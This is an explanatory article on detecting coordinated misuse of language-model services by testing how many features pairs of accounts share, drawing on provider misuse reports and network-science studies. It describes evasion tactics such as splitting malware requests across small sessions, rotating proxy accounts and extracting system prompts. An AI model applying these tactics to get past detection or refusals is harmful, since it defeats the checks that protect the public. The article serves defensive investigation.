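# Hypergeometric co-occurrence tests for finding accounts that misuse language models together

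## Why look for misuse across groups of accounts?

Hypergeometric co-occurrence testing is a statistical method for judging whether two accounts on an online service have more in common than coincidence would explain. An investigator lists features that an account may have, such as a rare phrase, a web link, or a prompt template (a block of instructions that a user sends repeatedly with small changes). The investigator then counts how many features two accounts share and calculates how often chance alone would produce a count that high. If chance is an unlikely explanation, the investigator links the two accounts, and linked accounts form groups that may have a single owner. The method comes from network science, the study of systems as points and connections, and researchers have tried it mostly on public social media posts.

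Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related problem. Their rules forbid fraud and covert propaganda, among other things, and people who break the rules on a large scale often spread the work over many accounts. A second account lets them get around a usage limit, and if they have a few thousand accounts, losing one to a ban matters little. Here, an *operator* is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts, and *coordinated misuse* is the use of several accounts for one purpose that the provider's or platform's rules forbid.

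### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

A model provider such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, receives its customers' prompts and produces the outputs. It also has account data, including email addresses, payment methods, IP addresses, and request metadata (technical details sent with each request). A social platform such as X or Facebook has similar records about its users, but the text it has is what they chose to post. Outside researchers usually have only the public posts.

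Platforms and model providers also see misuse at different stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, explains this for influence operations, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion. A platform usually first sees such an operation when its posts are already circulating. A provider may see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting text, but cannot see what happens to the text after it leaves the chat window. Anthropic relies on public sources and data from other companies to find out.

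An operation that runs many sites and accounts on the open web can appear to a model provider as a single account. One of Anthropic's cases involved about 70 news sites posing as independent local newsrooms, about 70 matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. On Claude, the operation used one account, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The coordination was visible in public on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. An overlap test could have compared the websites or the X accounts, but Anthropic's logs held no second account to compare. In five of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic describes removing a single account.

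Sometimes a model provider and a social media platform need each other's information to investigate an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the company banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that wrote web articles and short comments, and matched the comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings, and Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection.

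A provider's view is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so no provider sees all of it. Some text is also never logged. Anthropic found that one reseller, which served virologists in countries where Claude is not sold, sent requests through a service with zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps the content. For such traffic, investigators have little more than account data.

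### Why a single account can look harmless

The clearest example is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Doing it covertly with a competitor's model breaks the competitor's terms of service and requires many outputs. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives a prompt like those the company had seen in such campaigns, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and offer insights based on real data and complete reasoning. An honest customer could have written that prompt. The campaign was detectable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A reviewer who reads only one account's history cannot see this pattern.

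Fraud can hide in the same way. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, voiced by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed that the apps were falsely advertised or that they charged for messages.

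Other operators split a forbidden task into pieces. An Iranian malware developer in the same report used free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations and presented the work as small web-development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked less well when the developer spread the pieces over later, smaller sessions.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that looks for patterns in an operator's behaviour rather than at isolated exchanges with a model. This is sensible, but it leaves open what counts as a pattern. Two accounts may both ask for "a professional tone", for example, without being connected.

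### Features, overlaps and chance

A *feature* is anything that an account either has or lacks and can share with another account. An *account-feature table* has a row for each account and a column for each feature, with a mark where the account has the feature. Network scientists also call it a bipartite network, because it connects accounts to features. The table below is an invented example with four accounts and six features.

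| Account | Odd misspelling | Long prompt template | Link to an obscure site | Link to a big newspaper | "Make it sound natural" | "Put it in a table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| C | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

The *overlap* of two accounts is the number of features they share. A and B have an overlap of three, and C and D have an overlap of two. D shares one feature with A and one with B, while C shares none with either.

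To judge whether an overlap of three is large, we need a *null model*, which describes how features would be distributed across accounts if nobody were coordinating them. In the simplest null model, each account draws its features at random from the full set, called the *feature universe*, and never draws the same one twice. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null model, of an overlap at least as large as the one in the table.

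With six features, we can find the p-value by counting. There are 20 ways to choose three features out of six. If A's three are fixed and B's three are drawn at random, only one of the 20 possible draws matches A completely, so the p-value for A and B is 1/20, or 0.05. For C and D, we count the draws that share at least two features with C. Nine share exactly two and one shares all three, which makes 10 out of 20, a p-value of 0.5. This means half of all random pairs would overlap at least as much as C and D do. An overlap of one, such as that between A and D, has a p-value of 0.95, so it is not evidence that the accounts are linked. The hypergeometric test does the same count with a formula that works for any number of features.

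The p-value of 0.05 for A and B is weak evidence, since one random pair in twenty would match at least as closely. In real tables, which have thousands of columns, a full match on several features is far harder to attribute to chance. The 0.05 is the chance of an overlap at least this large if A and B drew their features independently. It is not the chance that A and B are innocent, which also depends on how common coordinated accounts are. The null model also assigns the same probability to an odd misspelling as to "make it sound natural", although the phrase is much more common in real prompts.

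### What the providers disclosed about linking accounts

In its February post, Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them from MiniMax. That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a working programmer.

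The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell model access through large pools of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This complicates the idea of a common operator, because the reseller controls the accounts and the AI company is one of its clients. Two accounts in the same pool may share hardly any text. Anthropic's September report describes a single account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

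Anthropic gives the most detail about how it connected accounts in the DeepSeek campaign, where the accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. It says more about how it attributed the campaigns to companies, citing correlated IP addresses, request metadata, signs of common infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted that company's public product plans. But identifying who runs a group of accounts is a separate step from deciding which accounts belong to it. Anthropic does not say how similar two prompts had to be, how many shared signals were enough to link two accounts, or how often its tools linked accounts by mistake. It gives no margin of error for its figure of 24,000. Anthropic also had an interest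 in the conclusion, since it used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The September report covers a bigger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 850 each. Every request carried the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. But the prompt stayed fixed, presumably because the training pipeline needed outputs in a uniform format. In a table of accounts and their features, the prompt would be a column marked for every account in the campaign.

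Anthropic says it finds proxy accounts through metadata and unspecified "signals of irregular activity", then tries to trace them to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

In one of the report's smaller cases, a person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A custom program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Counting shared features should work well for finding accounts like these, although Anthropic does not explain how it connected the 29.

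The other case involved supporters of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The accounts shared no infrastructure and gave no visible sign of coordination, but Anthropic found the same routine in every workspace. The operators worked on one AI agent platform, whose memory files held lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. Most of the output also replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media, though Anthropic could not establish how much central direction they received. Investigators should be cautious about treating the slogan as evidence of coordination, because a sincere supporter with no connection to the operation would use it too.

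A target of one of OpenAI's bans has made that objection in public. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced the removal of a "cluster" of Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, quotes the institute's reply that citations of its work by third parties are not evidence of coordination or common purpose. This is logically correct, and it applies to every shared link in an account-feature table. It is less convincing as a defence of the institute, because OpenAI had checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were real academic papers under the wrong authors' names.

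OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an October 2026 case involving two sets of accounts that the company had banned. The first, which it called Dark Clark, came from Russia and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The second, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. On a six-point impact scale, OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian articles 4. Most of the campaigns it tracks get a 1 or a 2.

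The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also discussed wages, hirings and firings at the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A social platform would never have seen those documents. An overlap count would not have added much to them, since one such report is incriminating by itself.

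Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, mentions that the accounts had in common the language of their prompts, mainly Russian in one set and Persian in the other, and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many innocent people share those traits, so OpenAI must have had other evidence. It did not attribute either operation to a specific organisation, but it pointed to signs of a link between the Russian one and Politology, a successor to the influence work of the Wagner mercenary group. Johnson, Antoniuk and NPR do not report how many accounts were in either set or how OpenAI decided which accounts belonged together.

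No model provider appears to have said publicly that it uses a hypergeometric test on its accounts. The closest statement is in the February post, where Anthropic says it has built tools for identifying coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Those tools might count exact shared features, compare the meaning of requests, or do something else. Providers have an obvious motive for secrecy, because operators could use a published threshold to work out how much they need to vary. But it also prevents anyone outside Anthropic from checking whether a simple overlap count would have caught the 29 Bangladeshi accounts earlier than Anthropic did, or how many innocent customers it would have caught too. Public evidence on such tests comes mostly from social media, where researchers can collect the posts themselves.

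## Which shared features point to a common operator?

Two accounts that share a feature may have the same operator, or they may have copied the same source, installed the same app, or asked the same model the same question. A shared feature is good evidence of a common operator only if those other explanations are unlikely, and their likelihood varies a lot between kinds of feature.

### The fox8 botnet

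In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe a botnet on Twitter (now X), a group of automated accounts under common control. They found it because its operator made a mistake. ChatGPT's refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model", and some operators' software posted these refusals as if they were normal tweets.

Yang and Menczer searched for those words in public tweets from October 2022 to April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, most of which were innocent. Of 100 accounts they checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output.

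Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and took all their articles from real ones. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three, an eighth of those that had posted the phrase, and named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. An investigator who relied on the phrase alone would have included 7,972 accounts from outside the botnet.

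The links were used to define the group, so they cannot also confirm that it is real, but other evidence does. Two of the three domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later, and the sites shared an IP address. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, with suspiciously little variation. Replies connected 0.2% of the possible pairs within fox8, against 0.016% of pairs among the outsiders. The outsiders make a better comparison than random Twitter users because many of them had also discussed AI and might have talked to each other for that reason.

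The fox8 accounts looked ordinary when judged one at a time. Botometer, a program that scores how automated a Twitter account appears, missed almost all of them, and GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, gave their tweets scores near zero. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the accounts and found that the bots' mix of posts, replies and retweets changed over time about as much as a human's does, although the kind of content they posted changed more.

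Yang and Menczer did not calculate how likely the accounts were to share these links by chance. The three websites were so obscure that the calculation would probably have added little.

### What accounts can share

Anyone who can read public posts on a social platform can search them for model refusals that were posted by mistake. The main innocent explanation for a match is that someone was quoting a refusal. The same words are nearly useless for linking accounts in a model provider's logs, because they appear in the history of every customer whose request the model has refused.

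Rare sequences of words appear in both public posts and a provider's prompts and outputs. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) used sequences of hashtags, because they expected an operator to paraphrase a tweet but keep the hashtags that reach the intended audience. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that had posted an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group they found on one day had 404 accounts, which all acted together through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Share buttons on news websites similarly fill in the same words for every reader who clicks.

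Spoken words were even less useful in a study of TikTok videos about the 2024 US election. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, transcribed the speech and linked accounts with similar transcripts. This linked far too many accounts, because TikTok users constantly reuse clips of the same speeches and news reports. Comments were no more useful, because people who comment on the same video tend to say similar things.

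Language models also sometimes cite books or articles that do not exist. An invented title is a promising feature because two people are unlikely to make up the same one independently. Readers can find it in a published text, and the provider can find it in the model's output. But two customers who ask the same model the same question may get the same invented title, and once it is online, honest writers may copy it. A provider could measure the first risk by asking its model the same question many times. Real papers listed under the wrong authors' names, like those on the International Burke Institute's website, raise a similar problem, because two sites with the same wrong attribution probably have a common source, but that source may not be their operator.

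Prompt templates and system prompts are visible to the provider and to any reseller that passes them on, but not to a social platform. Honest customers can have the same prompt because they copied it from a public collection or work for the same company. Prompts can also be stolen. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can extract the system prompts of commercial applications more than 80% of the time. If a competitor runs a stolen prompt from its own account, the two accounts share a long, distinctive text even though one customer stole it from the other.

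Chen and colleagues proposed a way for an application's owner to check a suspected copy without seeing its system prompt. The owner sends at least 25 questions to both applications, collects three answers to each, and converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the owner measures how close the suspect's answers are to the original's. Any two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike, so the owner subtracts a baseline, which is the closeness of answers that a model gives under an unrelated prompt in the same field. A positive difference on most questions points to a copy.

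The August 2026 study tested this on 288,000 responses from four model families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) to questions from eight public benchmarks. On average, the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in the outputs. The figure was 1.7% for a general knowledge test, where most questions have one right answer, and 42.9% for school mathematics, where different prompts led to different styles of reasoning.

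Chen and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, here the probability that a random question put to a copy gets a higher score than one put to an unrelated application. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC averaged 0.876 when both applications used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. On one task with short answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

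This method could help an outside researcher who suspects that two chatbots run on the same instructions. A provider does not need it to compare its own customers, because the provider can read their system prompts. Chen and colleagues recommend the method only for checking an existing suspicion, and they did not try it on a provider's logs.

Links and targets (the people, organisations or sites that an operator promotes or attacks) are easiest to see on a social platform, because a provider sees them only if they appear in a prompt or an output. In TikTok data, Luceri and colleagues found 16 accounts in August 2024, and 33 in September, whose links all led to a page promoting a film associated with a US presidential candidate. These accounts also posted identical videos within five minutes of each other, whereas the links alone could have come from sincere supporters.

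Account infrastructure, such as IP addresses, devices and payment cards, is normally visible only to the service itself. Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) made early use of it in *EvilCohort*, a system that linked accounts at a large webmail provider by counting the IP addresses they shared. They reasoned that criminals have a limited number of infected computers and must reuse them across accounts.

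Judging accounts separately by how many IP addresses they used worked badly, since 32% of the accounts that used ten or more in a day had sent no spam. When Stringhini and colleagues instead looked for groups of accounts that shared addresses, they estimated that 1.7% of the accounts they flagged were false positives. Over five months, their system, EvilCohort, flagged 1,217,830 accounts, about 1.9% of them potential mistakes.

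Those estimates are generous, because a whole group counted as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers. About 41% of the flagged accounts had sent nothing that the provider's filter marked as spam on the day EvilCohort flagged them. Some may have been criminals the filter missed, and others may have been innocent. The strict threshold caught fewer than 10% of the known spamming accounts, while a threshold of two addresses caught more than half.

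Honest people share IP addresses when they use the same office network or Tor, an anonymity network whose users all appear to connect from its exit points. Residential proxies, like those in the Alibaba campaign, can instead make accounts in a single pool appear to come from unrelated homes.

### From raw logs to an account-feature table

Most of these traces need cleaning before they can become columns in a table. Suppose two accounts send these prompts: "Write a 90-word comment by a nurse in Ohio about fuel prices!" and "write a 120-word comment by a farmer in Texas about fuel prices". The texts don't match exactly, but an investigator can lowercase them, strip the punctuation, and replace numbers, jobs and places with placeholders. Both prompts then become "write a [number]-word comment by a [job] in [place] about fuel prices", which counts as one feature.

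Another option is to cut the text into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The template above has 12 words and gives eight such sequences, so accounts can still match if the operator rewrites one end of it. But one copied sentence then produces eight shared features, which makes the overlap look much less likely to occur by chance than it is.

Luceri and colleagues reduced each link to its domain by dropping the page path and any tracking codes. This would not match the links from the accounts promoting the film, which used slightly different domains that redirected to the same page. An investigator would have to follow those links to merge them. Pacheco and colleagues studied images in tweets about the Hong Kong protests. They recorded how much of each shade of red, green and blue an image contained, and treated images with the same colour profile as one feature. In one group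 of accounts, this merged 59 separate image links, including copies with different cropping and brightness.

For texts that are only loosely similar, researchers often compare embeddings and accept pairs above a cut-off. In the TikTok study, Luceri and colleagues removed punctuation, links, emojis and very common words, discarded texts of fewer than four words, and then used a cut-off of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The investigator must still group the similar pairs into features. Text A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so the investigator needs another rule to decide whether all three belong in one column.

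The next step is to remove features that only one account has, since they can never add to an overlap, and accounts with too little activity to compare. When Pacheco and colleagues studied usernames that passed between Twitter accounts, they kept only those that at least two accounts had used. They also removed accounts with little activity, for example those with fewer than five image tweets in the Hong Kong data.

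Features that almost every account has are also of little use, and an investigator can delete any feature shared by more than a chosen number of accounts. This is risky because a large campaign makes its own features popular. A limit of 1,000 accounts per feature would have deleted the prompt that thousands of accounts sent in the Alibaba campaign. Deleting features also shrinks the feature universe, which changes the p-value even if the overlap stays the same.

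Rarity weighting is a gentler alternative. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives each feature of an account this weight:

weight = (number of times the account used the feature) × log(number of accounts ÷ popularity)

With 100,000 accounts and base-10 logarithms, the second factor is 4 for a link that ten accounts have posted and 0.3 for one that 50,000 have posted. It is 0 for a feature that every account has. Researchers then compare two accounts by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the accounts share no features.

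Pacheco and colleagues used this method in two of their case studies and kept the top 0.5% of links between accounts, ranked by similarity. A fixed share like this always flags some accounts, even if none are coordinating. They left the design of a null model to future work. The hypergeometric test has a null model, but it doesn't use weights.

### Unusual compared with what?

How common a feature is depends on whose texts the investigator counts. A word may be rare in human writing but common among people who write with ChatGPT, so two people may share it only because they both use ChatGPT.

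*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives a sense of the size of this effect. It projects each word's use forward from the 2018–2022 trend and compares this with 32,630 abstracts from 2026. The Korean word for "mere" was 11 times as common as expected, an excess of 11.2 percentage points, which implies that it appeared in about 12% of abstracts rather than the expected 1%. Two unrelated abstracts would both contain the word in about one pair in 8,000 at the expected rate, but one in 66 at the 2026 rate. A null model based on older writing would therefore make this shared word look 121 times as unlikely as it is. The increase is consistent with the spread of language models, but it cannot show which abstracts a model helped to write.

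Whole phrases can recur as well. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent dozens of models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both put "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". An investigator who found that motto on two self-help pages might easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the pages had the same owner.

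Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not account for all of the similarity.

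Models strongly favour some answers over others. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But people have used that image since Heraclitus, and nobody can say whether the models overuse it without a matching set of human answers.

An overlap test on phrases depends more on wording than on meaning, and models differ more in wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on a scale where 0 means answers from two models are no more alike than random answers, and 1 means they are as alike as two answers from the same model. Overall meaning scored 0.905, shared word sequences 0.341, typical openings 0.115 and typical closings 0.101.

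Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. The models were mostly small, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. If they follow the same trend, honest customers of the same model will get increasingly similar answers.

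A provider should therefore count how common an output phrase is among other outputs of the same model version, ideally in answers to similar requests. It can do this because it knows which model wrote each text. An outside researcher looking at public posts usually has to guess the model, and faces the same difficulty when using AI-text detectors on a platform where many honest users write with models. Prompts are often a safer source of features than outputs, although some customers have a model write their prompts too. The person in Bangladesh who requested fake news in fixed batches had probably chosen the batch sizes, which would have been just as distinctive with any other model.

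## How does the hypergeometric test turn an overlap into a probability?

An investigator can read the overlap of any two accounts from a clean account-feature table. To calculate how often chance would produce an overlap that large, the investigator also needs the size of the feature universe and the number of features each account has.

### Drawing features from an urn

The test models the universe of features as an urn of *N* balls, one for each feature. The *a* balls for account A's features are red, and the other *N* − *a* are white. The null model treats account B's *b* features as *b* balls drawn at random without replacement. Each red ball drawn is a feature the two accounts share.

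Mathematicians write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. B can draw C(*N*, *b*) different sets of balls, all equally likely. A set with exactly *x* red balls combines *x* of the red balls with *b* − *x* of the white ones, and there are C(*a*, *x*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) ways to do that. Dividing one count by the other gives the hypergeometric formula:

P(exactly *x* shared) = C(*a*, *x*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) ÷ C(*N*, *b*)

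In the earlier example with six features and three per account, the formula gives 3 × 3 ÷ 20 = 9/20 for exactly two shared features, which matches the count by hand.

The p-value of an observed overlap is the sum of these probabilities from that overlap up to the largest possible one, which is the smaller of *a* and *b*. Swapping the two accounts does not change the result.

Each of B's draws has a chance of *a*/*N* of being red, so the expected overlap is *ab*/*N*. The variance, which measures how widely the overlap spreads around that value, is:

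variance = *b* × (*a*/*N*) × (1 − *a*/*N*) × (*N* − *b*)/(*N* − 1)

The last factor is there because B never puts a ball back. Each red ball that B draws leaves fewer red balls for later draws, so the overlap varies slightly less than it otherwise would.

Christiaan Huygens knew the formula from gambling problems in 1657, according to *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022). Ecologists use it to judge whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would explain. *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems* (Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues, 2010) applied it to the kind of network that links accounts through shared features.

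### Two accounts with four features in common

Suppose the universe holds 10,000 features, account A has 50 of them, account B has 40, and they share four. The features could be prompts in a model provider's logs or links in public posts.

The expected overlap is 50 × 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2, so most random pairs of this size share nothing. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Shared features | Probability of exactly this many | p-value (this many or more) |
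|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.0159 | 0.0169 |
| 3 | 0.00098 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The p-value for four shared features is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one random pair in 22,600.

The numbers inside the formula are enormous (B could draw about 10¹¹² different sets), but there is a shortcut for checking the table. The probability of *x* + 1 shared features is the probability of *x* multiplied by (*a* − *x*)(*b* − *x*) and divided by (*x* + 1)(*N* − *a* − *b* + *x* + 1). For example, multiplying 0.818, the probability of no shared features, by 2,000/9,911 gives 0.165, the probability of exactly one.

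Counting standard deviations instead of computing the sum makes the probability far too small. The variance here is 0.198 and the standard deviation 0.445, so an overlap of four is 8.5 standard deviations above the expected value. On a bell curve, a result that extreme would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small by a factor of more than a trillion. The true distribution is lopsided, because an overlap cannot fall below zero and usually is zero. Mainali and colleagues warn against standardised scores for this reason.

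The table also shows that the p-value can take only certain values. If an investigator links every pair with a p-value below 0.01, two accounts of this size need at least three shared features to be linked. Only 0.1% of random pairs have that many, so the real false-positive rate is a tenth of the nominal 1%. This makes the test conservative, particularly for accounts with few features.

### The same calculation as Fisher's exact test

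Most statistical software offers this calculation as Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two yes-or-no properties are related. Here, the two properties of each of the 10,000 features are whether A has it and whether B has it.

| | B has it | B lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has it | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| A lacks it | 36 | 9,914 | 9,950 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Fisher's test takes the row and column totals as given. Once the overlap in the top left cell is known, the other three cells follow by subtraction, so the probability of the whole table is the probability of an overlap of four. The one-sided version adds up the probabilities of all tables with an overlap of four or more, which gives the same p-value as the hypergeometric test.

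Some network researchers use a two-sided test, which also detects unusually small overlaps. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (Miccichè and Mantegna, 2019) describes how this can reveal banks that avoid lending to each other. A two-sided test wouldn't help in our example, because 82% of random pairs share no features, so even an overlap of zero would be unsurprising.

### What the test assumes

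An account with many features will share more of them with every other account. The test allows for this by comparing A and B only with random accounts of the same sizes, 50 and 40 features.

The hypergeometric test fixes the number of features each account has, but not the number of accounts that share each feature. In *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model*, Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021) call this null model the "fixed row model" and illustrate it with Darwin's finches. In every imagined version of the Galápagos, a finch species lives on the same number of islands as in reality, but an island may have more or fewer species. Likewise, the test treats a stock phrase found in half of all prompts as if it could just as well have been rare. Other null models also fix each feature's popularity, but they require more computation.

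The test also assumes that every feature in the universe is equally likely to turn up, that having one feature makes no other more likely (apart from the rule against drawing the same one twice), and that B's draws do not depend on A's. Mainali and colleagues add that the observations must be free of error, which is hard for a provider to meet if its logs have gaps or its cleaning rules sometimes merge unrelated prompts. If all of these conditions hold, the hypergeometric distribution is the only correct one for the overlap.

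An investigator hopes to disprove one premise of the null model, that the two accounts draw independently, but a small p-value only shows that the model as a whole fits badly. One operator may run both accounts, but popular phrases or a single copied sentence could also cause the poor fit.

Mainali and colleagues prove that only one of the two accounts has to draw its features at random, and the other can choose them in any way. An investigator who has already caught one account can therefore compare it with thousands of others without that account's odd habits invalidating the test. The other accounts must still behave like random draws, but they do so only roughly because honest users all prefer common phrases.

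### Which features belong in the universe?

An investigator can count each account's features, but the size of the universe, *N*, is partly a choice, and the result depends heavily on it. In the table below, the two accounts and their four shared features stay the same and only *N* changes.

| Features in the universe | Expected overlap | p-value for four shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.13 |
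| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The same overlap is unremarkable in the smallest universe but very strong evidence in the largest. When accounts hold only a small part of the universe, making it ten times as large divides the p-value by nearly ten for each shared feature. Going from 10,000 features to 100,000 therefore divides the p-value by about 8,900.

Geneticists have long faced this problem because they use the same test in enrichment analysis, which checks whether the genes that responded in an experiment overlap with a known group of genes more than chance would explain. The universe should be the genes the experiment could have detected. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) notes that a standard catalogue lists 78,000 human genes, of which a typical experiment on one tissue detects 12,000 to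 20,000. In its example data, 207 groups were significant with the detected genes as the universe, and using the whole catalogue added 601 false positives.

The universe can also be too small. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) found in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* that some popular programs drop any gene that belongs to no known group. Fixing this raised the number of significant results by 31% to 94% in six of seven datasets. In simulations where the right answers were known, the fix helped detect only 2.9% more of the real effects and lowered precision by 1.3%.

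The genetic rule also applies to accounts, so the universe should contain the features that both accounts could have shown, given their characteristics that are unrelated to coordination.

Language is the most obvious of these. Suppose a provider has recorded 100,000 features in all languages, of which 10,000 are in Persian, and two accounts write only in Persian. Testing them against all 100,000 features gives a p-value of 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, while testing them against only the Persian features gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. The first p-value is 8,900 times smaller only because the accounts share a language, and the same would happen with two unrelated accounts that write in Persian.

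The universe also depends on which product each customer uses and on when the accounts were active, because features appear and disappear. A customer who only types into a chat window has no developer's system prompt, so system prompts do not belong in the universe for any pair that includes that customer. The domains of the fox8 websites did not exist until February 2023, so links to them should not count towards the universe for accounts that were active only in January.

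It is harder to decide whether to restrict the universe by topic. Two accounts that both write about Congolese politics will share names and links for innocent reasons, and a universe limited to that topic would allow for this. But an operator also chooses the topic, and if the universe is limited to little more than the campaign, the campaign's own features will look ordinary. One reasonable approach is to restrict the universe by language, product and period, and to report separately how the results change when it is also restricted by topic.

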